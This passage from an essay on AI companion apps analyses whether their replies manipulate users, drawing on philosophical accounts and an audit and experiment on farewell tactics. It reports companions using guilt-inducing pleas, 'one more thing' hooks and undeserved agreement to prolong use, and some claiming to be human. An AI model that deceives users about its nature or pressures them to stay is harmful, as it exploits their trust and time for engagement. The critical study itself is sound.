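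The difference seems to be whether general knowledge is enough for people to discount the influence. A driver who reads "don't stop now" can discount it, just as a car buyer who knows that a salesman is on commission discounts his praise. A companion user can treat an obvious teaser the same way. Agreement is much harder to discount. If Luna tells a user that her sister was in the wrong, the user may know that apps are designed to hold attention but still can't tell from that whether Luna would have said so anyway. General knowledge is therefore enough for some replies but not others, which fits a suggestion in Susser and colleagues' shorter paper that manipulation may come in degrees.

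The critic must also show that the firm means to hide what it is doing. Chai has published its method, so it can hardly be hiding it. A firm that says nothing is a less clear case, since shops don't explain their shelf layouts either. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) distinguishes deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, and cites the view that withholding information can be deceptive when people clearly expect it or have been promised it. Users have some reason to expect candour from an app sold as a confidant, but less from a role-play app.

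A useful test of intent, from Belohrad, is whether the manipulator could be explicit and still succeed. For example, a companion could say, "I'm asking about your interview because people I ask stay subscribed." If the firm knows that admitting this would stop the question from working, it has a motive to hide the reason.

Critics can more easily show that the influence works. Susser and colleagues say that nobody has been manipulated unless the attempt affected a decision, and that outsiders can rarely prove this. They therefore concentrate on manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A firm that runs A/B tests has better evidence than a reasonable expectation, because it has measured how its replies change users' behaviour on average, though not how they affected any particular user.

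### Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure

The main objection to the account is that people often manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager nagging for a new phone, who hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike's guilt trip is manipulative even though Janice can see exactly what he is doing.

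Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. This may be true of many guilt trips, but Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so he has no reason to hide anything. In their longer paper, they argue instead that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and that if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason and the decision was hers.

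Cohen shows that many open influences are not coercion. If open seduction were coercion, an adulterer could escape all blame by proving that someone had openly seduced him. Drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know why the representatives are there. The visits evidently work, since the companies keep paying for them, but nobody coerces the doctors.

The remaining reply, that Janice acted on a bad reason, is harder to refute because it is partly a decision to use "manipulation" more narrowly than most people do. Susser and colleagues can still criticise Mike on other grounds, but they would have to class his guilt trip as persuasion, which they describe as the respectful kind of influence. That is a serious drawback of the definition. Requiring the intention to be hidden, rather than the influence, doesn't help much either, because Mike's intention is as plain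 as his method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that nagging or peer pressure depends on plausible deniability.

Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden but explains its appeal. If someone sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, it is hard to say why this isn't coercion. Defining manipulation as hidden influence avoids both problems. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, whether hidden or open, and the open cases are convincing enough to show that manipulation need not be hidden. Deliberately hiding an influence that plays on someone's weakness is still a good reason to call it manipulative, so the hidden-influence account is more useful for showing that a companion is manipulative than for showing that it isn't.

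### What a notice would have to reveal

Karpas reports that many American bills on chatbots would require regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. If the hidden fact is the firm's objective, these reminders don't reveal it. Nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, and Luria adds that knowing this doesn't change how people respond.

Susser and colleagues argue that a notice would protect people only if it made them understand who is influencing them, by what strategies and why. A notice about a companion would therefore have to name the firm, the measure it uses to select replies and the behaviour that this selection has favoured. It might read: "Our company chooses Luna's replies partly by predicting which will keep you chatting. This makes her more likely to raise something new when you say goodbye."

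They are sceptical of notices because short ones leave out what matters and full ones overwhelm the reader. The problem is less severe for AI companions. Klenk describes full algorithmic transparency as an accurate, reliable and comprehensive account of a decision's inputs and origins. Such an account of a reward model would be very long, but the objective can be stated in a sentence. Finding out which kinds of reply the objective has favoured takes more work, since the firm would have to compare selected replies with rejected ones. Timing also matters, because a user who read the notice when she signed up won't have it in mind months later.

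If she does understand it and have it in mind, the influence is no longer hidden, so on this account the manipulation is over, though the effect may continue. Cohen points to open-label placebos, pills that can help patients even when the doctor has told them that they are placebos. A companion's flattery might also keep working after disclosure. A firm could test this by showing a clear notice to a random half of its users. If they used the app less than the other half, some of the earlier use probably depended on ignorance. If there was no difference, users might have been content with the objective all along, or the replies might keep them using the app whether they know about it or not. In the second case, the notice probably hasn't dealt with everything people object to.

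Disclosure can itself become a means of manipulation. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) and *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) both argue this about algorithms in general. Luna, for example, could deliver the notice herself as a confession, saying, "I probably shouldn't tell you this, but the company wants me to keep you here." The user would learn the truth about the objective and might trust Luna more for admitting it. The notice should therefore come from the firm, outside the conversation.

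### Verdicts on the four cases

The hook "just one more thing" is manipulative for most users. It sounds like an afterthought, but the firm kept it because it delays people. Uber's message, by contrast, made its purpose obvious. Julian De Freitas, who studies companions' farewells at Harvard Business School, tells Karpas that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. A user who recognises the trick and stays because she is curious has made her own decision.

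The plea mostly doesn't count as manipulation on this account. The companion openly asks the user to stay and gives its suffering as the reason, so Susser and colleagues would have to treat it like Mike's guilt trip. On the hidden-intention variant, the plea can count as manipulation if the firm kept the line to reduce churn and passed it off as the character's distress. If the model merely picked the line up from romantic fiction, there is no hidden intention. Many people would call the plea more manipulative than the hook, which counts against the account.

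Whether the warm companion is manipulative depends on the feature. Remembering the sister's name is like the fast servers, since users expect a firm to add features that make people want to stay. But if the companion takes the user's side and she relies on its agreement when deciding whether to end a friendship or leave a job, she is relying on something the firm adjusted to keep her paying. The firm manipulates her if it knows this and deliberately keeps it from her, even though no single message is objectionable.

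On this account, the comparison companion is mostly not manipulative. Its users may know just as little about how the maker selects replies, but if they assume it picks the ones that do people good, they are roughly right. Identical messages can therefore count as manipulation from one companion and not from the other. A version that learned to turn dull at eleven at night because well-rested users give better ratings would still be manipulative. Its maker would be covertly steering people towards something it approves of, as the friends who posted articles about calories did. Unlike the maker of the warm companion, it could tell users this without much risk to its business.

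## Trickery: what a companion's language leads people to believe and feel

A companion that makes the plea hides nothing, but it gives the user a bad reason to stay. It very probably won't suffer if she leaves, so she feels guilty over nothing. Trickery accounts of manipulation start from complaints like this. On these accounts, manipulating someone means leading her into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion, an unwise desire or attention to the wrong thing.

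### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

The philosopher Robert Noggle set out the best-known version of the view that manipulation is trickery in 1996. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. She should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself thinks is right for her. He might do this by lying or by stirring up guilt or jealousy that the facts don't support. Claudia Mills holds a similar view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good", knowing that they are bad.

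Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts most of Noggle's account and tests it on pairs of cases. In one pair, a homeowner bakes cookies before showing the house because the smell makes buyers more inclined to make an offer, and a baker puts cookies in an open window because the smell brings people into the shop. Barnhill thinks only the homeowner is manipulating anyone, because a nice smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house.

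It follows that appealing to someone's emotions is not manipulative when the emotion fits the situation. Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. Similarly, a companion that makes a user feel proud of her job interview is not manipulating her if the interview went well.

Barnhill makes two changes to the account that matter for companions. Barnhill excludes plain lies, because lying already has its own name, and counts only faults of a kind that typically works against a person's interests or is likely to in the circumstances. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine is still manipulating him, because being swayed by flirtation usually serves people badly, even if it serves him well this time.

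### Faulty by whose standards?

Noggle and Mills judge the mental state by the influencer's own standards, while others, including Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein, ask whether it is actually faulty. If Mike sincerely believes Janice ought to feel as guilty as his guilt trip makes her feel, his sincerity makes no difference by the factual standard, but by Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating her, however excessive the guilt is. Barnhill's draft avoids this result by supposing that Mike himself thinks the guilt excessive and really objects to the cost of her holiday.

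The influencer's standard is hard to apply to a companion because it depends on what the influencer believes. If the influencer is the model, someone would have to establish whether the model in any sense believes its own words are false. If it is the firm, the verdict depends on what the staff believe. Suppose two rival founders each let their companion tell users "I missed you", but one sincerely thinks her companion has feelings and the other thinks his has none. By the influencer's standard, only the second founder is manipulating people, though both sets of users read the same words and form the same belief.

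The factual standard treats the two founders alike, but its verdict depends on whether companions have feelings. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a 2026 paper, classes a design as deceptive if the system claims human likeness, agency or selfhood, whether or not anyone intended the deception. Its reason is that such systems cannot have intentions or emotions, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think the question has to be settled separately for each capacity, from consciousness to understanding.

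A critic can object to a companion's claims about its feelings without proving them false. A jeweller who sells a ring as gold without testing it has wronged the buyer even if he has no idea whether it is gold. A firm whose companion says it missed someone is in much the same position, because it is inviting a belief for which it knows it has no good evidence.

### Why fluent text suggests a speaker

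Linguists have explained why people form such beliefs so readily. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that a reader works out what the author must have been trying to convey by choosing those words, rather than simply unpacking meaning from them, as people commonly suppose. To do this, the reader draws on what she knows of the author, what the two of them share, and what the author probably believes about the audience. Bender concludes that we have to imagine a mind behind language to make sense of it at all.

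When a friend asks "Your interview was today, wasn't it?", it means that she remembered and wants to know how it went, but the same question from a rival for the job might be a taunt. The reader can't understand the question without attributing some purpose to whoever asked it. When a companion sends the same message, the user interprets it in the same way and concludes that someone has had her interview in mind.

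Even a very simple program can lead people to treat it as if it understood them. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used simple rules to turn statements into questions, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Freire and colleagues call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it, just as knowing that a cloud is a cloud doesn't make the face go away. Their proposal is conceptual, and they don't measure how strong the effect is.

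Bender also holds that language models only manipulate the forms of words, but the argument about readers doesn't depend on this. Freire and colleagues point out that people judge agency, such as planning and self-control, separately from experience, such as pain and pleasure. Even if a companion reasons very well about how to prepare for an interview, that isn't evidence that it felt lonely while the user was there.

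*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues that firms choose to encourage the illusion of a conversation partner through the chat window, turn-taking and the words "I" and "me". Yet nobody is accountable for the text as a speaker normally would be. A user can hold a friend to a promise always to be there, but when a companion such as Luna makes the same promise, there is nobody to hold to it, and the firm may shut the app next month. Bender and Inie compare a chatbot with a child's plush toy, which we wouldn't call a friend without adding "imaginary". Most of their essay, however, is about how journalists and companies describe AI, so following its advice would change those descriptions more than it would change what companions write.

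### Nineteen ways of sounding like someone

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, catalogued the wording that makes chatbots seem human. They gathered 50 sources, such as news articles, social media posts and research papers, in which someone had described a chatbot's output as human-like or harmful. From these they took 395 cases, each a single user message and the chatbot's reply. At least two researchers checked each reply and marked every expression that someone might perceive as human, producing 3,954 annotations. They worked through the sources in batches of ten and stopped when a new batch contained no new types of expression.

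The result is a list of 19 types of expression, along with five broader things to look for: signs of inner states, social position, material existence, autonomy and skill in communication. These are some of the types that matter most for companions.

| Type of expression | Example | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | "Feeling bored" | XiaoIce |
| Vulnerability | "Don't use or manipulate me" | Google's LaMDA |
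| Recall and anticipation | "I will remember this conversation in a few months" | Claude 3 |
| Embodiment | "I hope I can have a chance to taste it" | Replika |
| Relationships | "proud of you!" | Kindroid |
| Reciprocation | "Someone also refused me today" | XiaoIce |
| Chosen style | "Whatcha up to?" | Kindroid |

Some of these claims mislead people more than others, because claims that suit a computer are easier to believe. When a Kindroid companion suggested brunch, the user asked how that could work with an AI. DeVrio and colleagues mention a chatbot that claimed to have watched its developers through their webcams, which sounds more feasible for software than eating a meal. By the same reasoning, "I was thinking about you" is probably more misleading from a companion than "I baked you a cake".

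A chatbot can also seem human when it denies being human, because a statement like "I'm just a language model!" suggests that it can reflect on what it is. DeVrio and colleagues therefore doubt that simple rules, such as requiring a chatbot to say it isn't human, will solve the problem.

The list doesn't measure how strongly each type of expression affects people, because the researchers deliberately included anything that might strike someone as human. Their examples are also public, in English and often notorious. Fifteen of the 50 sources concern Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was briefly famous for its outbursts, and seven concern Replika. The researchers also found that little earlier work had considered expressions of vulnerability, such as the plea.

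### "I missed you"

Suppose a user returns after three days and Luna writes, "I missed you."

Taken as an assertion, the sentence implies that Luna lived through those three days and missed the user. Even someone who thinks language models may have feelings should doubt this, because in an ordinary companion app the model runs only when there is a message to write. For most of those three days, the app held a record of past chats, but nothing was running that could have noticed the user's absence. A user who takes Luna at her word ends up with a false belief, and perhaps some guilt about having stayed away.

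"I missed you" may be true as fiction, because the Luna of the story did miss her. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, think people engage with such systems by making believe that the artificial agent has a life of its own and imagining what it does when they aren't looking. Replika's diary of what its character "did" while the user was away gives them material for this make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within the make-believe. If that is right, nobody has asserted anything, so "I missed you" can't be a lie.

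"I missed you" might also be a social routine, like a hotel receptionist's "Lovely to see you again". Linguists call such expressions phatic, meaning that they maintain contact rather than inform. DeVrio and colleagues note that when a Replika wrote "Thanks for creating me", it expressed gratitude if read as sincere but no emotion if read as politeness. "I missed you" works poorly as a routine, though, because most people would mind learning that a friend had never missed them, whereas a hotel guest wouldn't mind learning that the receptionist says the same to everyone.

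The words fit all three readings, so which one is right depends on the setting and the user. A firm can encourage the fictional reading with a storyline and an obvious label, or discourage it by advertising a companion that truly cares. The firm is most blameworthy if it relies on users taking the words as an assertion and then tells critics that everyone knew they were fiction.

### Companions that say they are human

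A serious question should interrupt a fiction. If someone in the audience asks an actor whether the smoke is real, he should drop his part and answer. In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked seven characters on five companion or chatbot services whether they were human. Five said yes, two of them on Character.ai and one each on Nastia, Nomi and Kindroid. Pi and another Nastia character said no.

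The test was small and informal. Phillips varied the wording, kept screenshots and published short extracts, but did not say how the characters had been set up. Three of the five characters that said yes were playing obvious parts. One was Oscar Wilde, who would fool few adults, and the other two said that time travel complicated the matter.

The other two are harder to excuse as role-play. The Nastia character claimed to be "fully flesh and blood" and asked what had made Phillips wonder. The Nomi character said it definitely thought it was human. When Phillips then asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it called itself a Nomi but said it couldn't tell whether it was truly an AI. Seven conversations are too few to establish how common such answers are, but they show that some companions were still giving them in late 2026.

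Noggle would call a false "yes" manipulation if whoever is responsible for it knows that it is false. Barnhill would call it a lie, which hardly excuses the firm. Such claims can also be dangerous. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, cites a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who died after falling on his way to a New York apartment. The chatbot that suggested the visit had assured him that it was real, and he believed it, whatever the firm intended.

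### Is it all make-believe?

Most users know they are talking to software, and this gives defenders of companions their best reply. People cry over *Anna Karenina* without believing Anna existed, and nobody accuses Tolstoy of tricking them. If companion users are joining in a pretence, as readers do, nobody has deceived them either.

Some evidence suggests that people can separate the pretence from the facts. In *8bit-GPT* (2025), volunteers talked to a chatbot on obsolete Macintosh computers. One was happy to use human terms for convenience "while keeping the understanding that it is fundamentally just math". In the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Tom Roberts, Krueger's co-author, says that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory and don't worry that it gets lonely between chats.

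However, the defence doesn't cover everyone, because it assumes that users know they are being offered a fiction. Fisher, who favours treating AI agents as fictional individuals, says in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* that developers should make this explicit to users. A character that claims to be human does the opposite. PRISM's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship* refers to evidence that a significant portion of users believe their companions are conscious, but notes that data are limited. According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), people who use companion chatbots more also attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT. Using companions may lead people to do this, or people who readily see minds in machines may be more drawn to companions.

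A harder case for the defence is the user who knows all the facts and still feels obliged or bereaved. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people who attribute intentions to a chatbot even though they know it is programmed. It also cites studies in which Replika users cared for their companion's supposed well-being, and some reported "genuine grief" after the company changed how it behaved. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines what people posted online after a companion was discontinued or altered. Those who had thought of it as a partner, soulmate or relative wrote about heartbreak, while those who had treated it more as a tool complained about disruption to a service. The first group would presumably have had qualms about wiping their companion's memory, so Roberts's description seems to fit more casual users better. People who post about a loss are likely to be those who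 feel it most, though.

Grief alone doesn't show that anyone has been tricked. Readers grieve for fictional characters, and a user who loses her companion has a real loss too, because she no longer has her nightly habit or a conversation partner with a record of her year. Sadness about that is fitting. It would be faulty only if she mourned as though a person had died, and even then her beliefs might be accurate.

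A user who stays online so that Luna won't be lonely feels obliged to stay and guilty about leaving, whereas someone who puts down *Anna Karenina* at midnight doesn't feel that she is abandoning Anna. The user's guilt makes sense only if there is someone she could wrong. If she believes there is nobody, her guilt doesn't fit her own beliefs. Noggle's account covers faulty emotions as well as faulty beliefs, so a defender can't answer the charge of manipulation just by saying that nobody was deceived.

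The defender can answer that games have duties too. Children feed virtual pets and feel bad when they forget, and the guilt is part of the fun. This answer is fair so long as the guilt stays in the game. But suppose an actor plays a beggar so well that the audience weeps, then passes round a hat, still in character, and keeps the money. People who gave because they pitied the beggar would have a complaint, even though they knew they were watching a play. A companion's plea is similar because the suffering is fictional, but the user gives up real time and sleep, and the firm that gains from this is outside the story.

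Some users fall between believing that a companion likes them and pretending that it does. Kaczmarek's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked* discusses emotional relationships with AI as possible cases of self-deception, in which a person goes along with a feeling she has reason to distrust. Such a user shares responsibility for her mistake, but that doesn't absolve the firm. We still blame flatterers, even though people who fall for flattery usually want to hear it.

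### Could a companion talk any other way?

Another defence is that human-like language is the natural way for these systems to communicate. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) notes that it can arise from training data as well as deliberate design, and can make conversations feel more natural and personal. DeVrio and colleagues agree that all language is fundamentally human, so no rewording could remove every trace of a speaker. Some human-sounding phrases are also useful. "I'm not sure" suggests a mind aware of its limits, but it also warns the user that the answer may be wrong. Treating emotional language as more human could also insult people who speak without much emotion.

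The argument over whether chatbots should say "I" is a good test of this defence. Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, wants them to drop the word, arguing that conversing with another "I" is entirely different from using an automated system. When she put this to ChatGPT, it replied that the pronoun is a grammatical convenience, and that nobody thinks a satnav is claiming to be conscious when it says "I have recalculated the route". Cooperman answered that a chatbot could avoid the pronoun by writing "Could you please rephrase that". In a *New York Times* article quoted on the blog FlowingData, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggests naming the firm instead, by replacing an apologetic refusal with a statement that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. This is clumsier than "I can't help with that", but it tells the user who made the decision.

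The satnav example suggests that we can separate harmless uses of "I" from misleading ones by replacing the word with a description of the system. "I can't open that file" becomes "this app can't open that file", which is true. "I remember your sister's name" becomes "this app has stored your sister's name", which is less charming but also true. "I missed you" becomes, at best, "you have been away for three days", which loses what made the original touching. So "I" can be justified as a convenient shorthand in the first two sentences but not in the third.

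Luria argues that little would be lost by giving up sentences of the third kind. A companion can offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes", for example by saying that the user's day sounds exhausting and asking what would help. Some users would surely find this colder, and app reviewers tend to praise human-likeness. That is a stronger reason to let people choose a companion that speaks as a character, with the fiction clearly marked, than to have a companion make claims about its feelings to someone who hasn't asked for a story.

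### The four cases as trickery

The hook leads the user to think that Luna has something particular left to tell her. Usually Luna doesn't yet, because the model writes the teaser first and generates what follows only when the user replies. The firm knows this and kept the line anyway, so the hook is manipulative by either standard, though only mildly if what follows turns out to be interesting. The hook would not be a trick if Luna's "one more thing" were a reminder that the user had asked for.

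The plea is the clearest case of trickery. It invites either a false belief that Luna will suffer or misplaced guilt, and knowing that Luna is software protects the user only against the false belief. If the firm knowingly kept the line, it is manipulating the user even by Noggle's standard. If the model picked the line up from romantic fiction and nobody at the firm noticed, the guilt is still misplaced, but it is less clear who, if anyone, is manipulating her. In a drama the user asked for, the same line may be harmless until it starts to keep her awake. A user who neither believes the plea nor feels guilty may still find it awkward to leave, and the trickery account misses this case because nobody has tricked her. Noggle's later "Mistake Account" tries to cover such cases by including choices that people make against their better judgement.

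Whether the warm companion tricks the user depends on the message. Remembering her sister's name misleads nobody, and it is reasonable for her to be glad when the companion asks about the interview. Taking her side in most things is more serious, because it can give her false beliefs about her own life. If she was unfair to her sister and Luna tells her she wasn't, Luna misleads her whether or not it has a mind. Undeserved agreement is trickery by the factual standard, but by the influencer's standard the firm must also know that its companion agrees too much.

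The comparison companion sends the same messages, so by the factual standard it misleads people just as often. Its maker has a better motive, but undeserved agreement is still false. The influencer's standard gives some basis for distinguishing the two companions, because a maker who tunes the companion on users' later judgements has some grounds for thinking its reassurance was sound, unlike one who tunes it on subscriptions. Those grounds are weaker than they seem, since a user whose companion persuaded her that she was right will probably report later that it did her good.

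## Pressure: companions that ask users not to leave

Some users know that Luna is software, don't believe that she will suffer and don't feel guilty, yet still find it hard to close the app while she begs them to stay. Nobody has tricked them, and the begging is not hidden. Pressure accounts of manipulation are meant to cover such cases. On these accounts, one person can manipulate another by making refusal unpleasant, but not unpleasant enough to count as coercion.

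### Making refusal awkward

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of the account in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor wants a patient to take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should, but the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset the doctor, so the patient takes the drug to stay on good terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as writing that the patient could resist without overwhelming difficulty, but that it would be "awkward and difficult" to do so.

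Joel Feinberg similarly places ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force that runs from physical compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation somewhere between coercion and requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver add that pressure becomes manipulative when the influencer gives up trying to convince someone in good faith and uses whatever will produce agreement. Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people, so influence without pressure may still be manipulative for another reason.

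The account needs some limit, because people often put legitimate pressure on each other. A customer who says she will shop elsewhere unless the store honours its guarantee is pressuring the store, but few people would call her manipulative. Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only if it plays on a weakness that will supposedly leave the person unable to resist. Marcia Baron instead treats manipulativeness as a vice of character, an excess in how far, how and for what ends someone tries to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when one ought to step in, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. Baron's view can't define manipulation by itself, since someone who keeps offering unwelcome but sound arguments also goes too far without manipulating anyone. It does make frequency relevant, which suits companions, because a protest like "So soon?" is hardly excessive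 once but might be if repeated every night for a year.

An AI companion has fewer ways to pressure a user than a doctor has to pressure a patient. It can plead, sulk or start a quarrel the next day, but the user can end any of these by closing the app. Almost all of the pressure therefore comes from how it feels to leave.

### Giving in against one's better judgement

Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that trickery and manipulative pressure, though they seem very different, both work through the target's mistakes. A trick leads someone to make a mistake in what she believes, feels or attends to. Manipulative pressure works only if its target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement, so she may see everything correctly and still make a mistake in what she does. Noggle concludes that manipulation is the attempt to get someone to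 make a mistake. He calls this the Mistake Account and defends it in a 2025 book and in a forthcoming article, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026).

Suppose a user has an early shift and thinks she should be asleep by eleven. Luna begs her to stay, and she is still there at midnight, even though she has thought the whole time that she should go. On the Mistake Account, the plea has worked on her the way manipulation does. A second user gets the same plea, writes "Night, back tomorrow" and goes to bed. He has given in a little, but it was reasonable to spend ten seconds typing for a pleasant parting, so he has made no mistake.

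The doctor's patient is a harder case for Noggle. The patient may have sensibly decided that staying on good terms with his doctor is worth taking a pill he has doubts about. He is then following his better judgement, yet Faden, Beauchamp and King count him as manipulated. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, also doubts that manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. Noggle can answer that his definition is about the attempt, so a doctor who hopes the patient will give in against his better judgement is manipulating him even if the patient turns out to have a good reason to comply. But a doctor who correctly expects the patient to weigh the relationship and comply isn't trying to cause a mistake. Using a patient's need for goodwill in this way still seems objectionable, and the plain pressure account explains why. The Mistake Account is more useful for deciding what evidence to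 look for, because it directs attention to whether people stay when they think they should leave.

### Why goodbyes are delicate

People can't politely end a conversation just by falling silent. In a 1973 paper, the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks found that two speakers take several steps to stop at the same point. One says something like "Well, anyway", which gives the other a last chance to bring up anything else. If nothing comes up, they exchange goodbyes, and each goodbye calls for one in return.

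The hook fits the usual routine of saying goodbye. A friend who has forgotten to mention the concert tickets says "Before you go, one more thing", and people have learned from experience that it is usually worth waiting to hear the rest. The plea withholds the goodbye that should come in return, so the user has to leave in the middle of an exchange.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, published as a book in 1987, helps explain why leaving a conversation feels rude. People want others to value them, and they want to act without interference. Leaving can seem like a slight because it suggests that one would rather be elsewhere, so people soften it with an excuse, an apology or a promise to talk soon. When a companion begs the user to stay, she has to choose between seeming to slight it and giving up what she wanted to do. Her habits of politeness serve her well with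 other people, and they persist even when she knows she is talking to software.

### How companions answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and two co-authors studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, using a pre-study, an audit and three experiments. In the pre-study, nearly a quarter of the users of three apps said goodbye before leaving, and they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. People who close the app without saying goodbye never see a reply, so farewell tactics can affect only a minority of departures.

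The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and a wellness app called Flourish. The team collected 200 replies from each app to a simulated user's goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now," after the companion had answered four messages. Two coders then checked each reply for six tactics.

| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of replies with any tactic |
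|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without its permission | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

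The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The plea belongs under emotional neglect and the hook under fear of missing out.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's results give an overall rate of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies), which excludes Flourish. Including Flourish's 200 replies lowers it to 31%. An early abstract put the overall rate at 43%, and the paper's closing discussion says "nearly half". Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a more recent abstract of the same research, says "over one-third".

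That rate applies to the first reply after a goodbye in a short conversation with a simulated user. A character who says "Leaving already?" and then wishes the user goodnight counts the same as one who argues for ten minutes. The team picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some may have been written to be clingy or menacing. A user who chose to chat with a gangster might want him to object when she leaves. The coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that the tactics are easy to recognise, but it doesn't show that every instance manipulates someone.

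Chai's low rate is surprising, since no firm has been more open about training its chatbots to prolong conversations. The team tested Chai through its programming interface, so the replies may differ from those in the app. Still, the result suggests that how a chatbot responds to a goodbye is not a reliable sign of whether its firm optimises for engagement. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without protest, although we can't tell from one app whether its focus on wellbeing is the reason.

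### What the replies do

The main experiment tested whether such replies keep people talking. The team recruited 1,178 adults online and dropped 17 who failed a simple check, leaving 1,161. Each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. They then saw a pop-up notice that their required time was over, and they had to send one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie answered with a friendly goodbye or with one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could end the conversation with a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

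| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
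| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics beat the friendly goodbye on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after the goodbye rose up to 14-fold. That figure refers to messages and seems to count only the increase, because 3.60 is almost 16 times 0.23. The absolute effects are modest. The hook added about 82 seconds and three or four messages, and the plea added 26 seconds and less than one message. Active users of Character.ai average two hours a day, so a tactic that added 82 seconds once a day would lengthen their use by about 1%.

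Some of the hook's effect comes from its wording, since users had to write back to find out what Jessie's "one more thing" was. After the plea, users sent about one message on average, which may often have been a second goodbye.

It is also unclear how well the experiment represents people who want to leave. The participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, not because they had decided to go. They were earning $3 for the session and hadn't been told they would be paid for extra time. Some may have stayed because they thought Jessie's reply was part of the task, while others may have hurried off to the next paid study. A tired user with an early shift has a reason to leave that the experiment didn't supply. So the experiment can't settle whether the tactics make people act against their better judgement, which is the question that matters for the Mistake Account.

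### Curiosity, annoyance and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The team then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a tactic's effect came through a given feeling, based on whether the tactic changed the feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer. This is weaker evidence about causes than the main result because the team assigned the replies at random but not the feelings.

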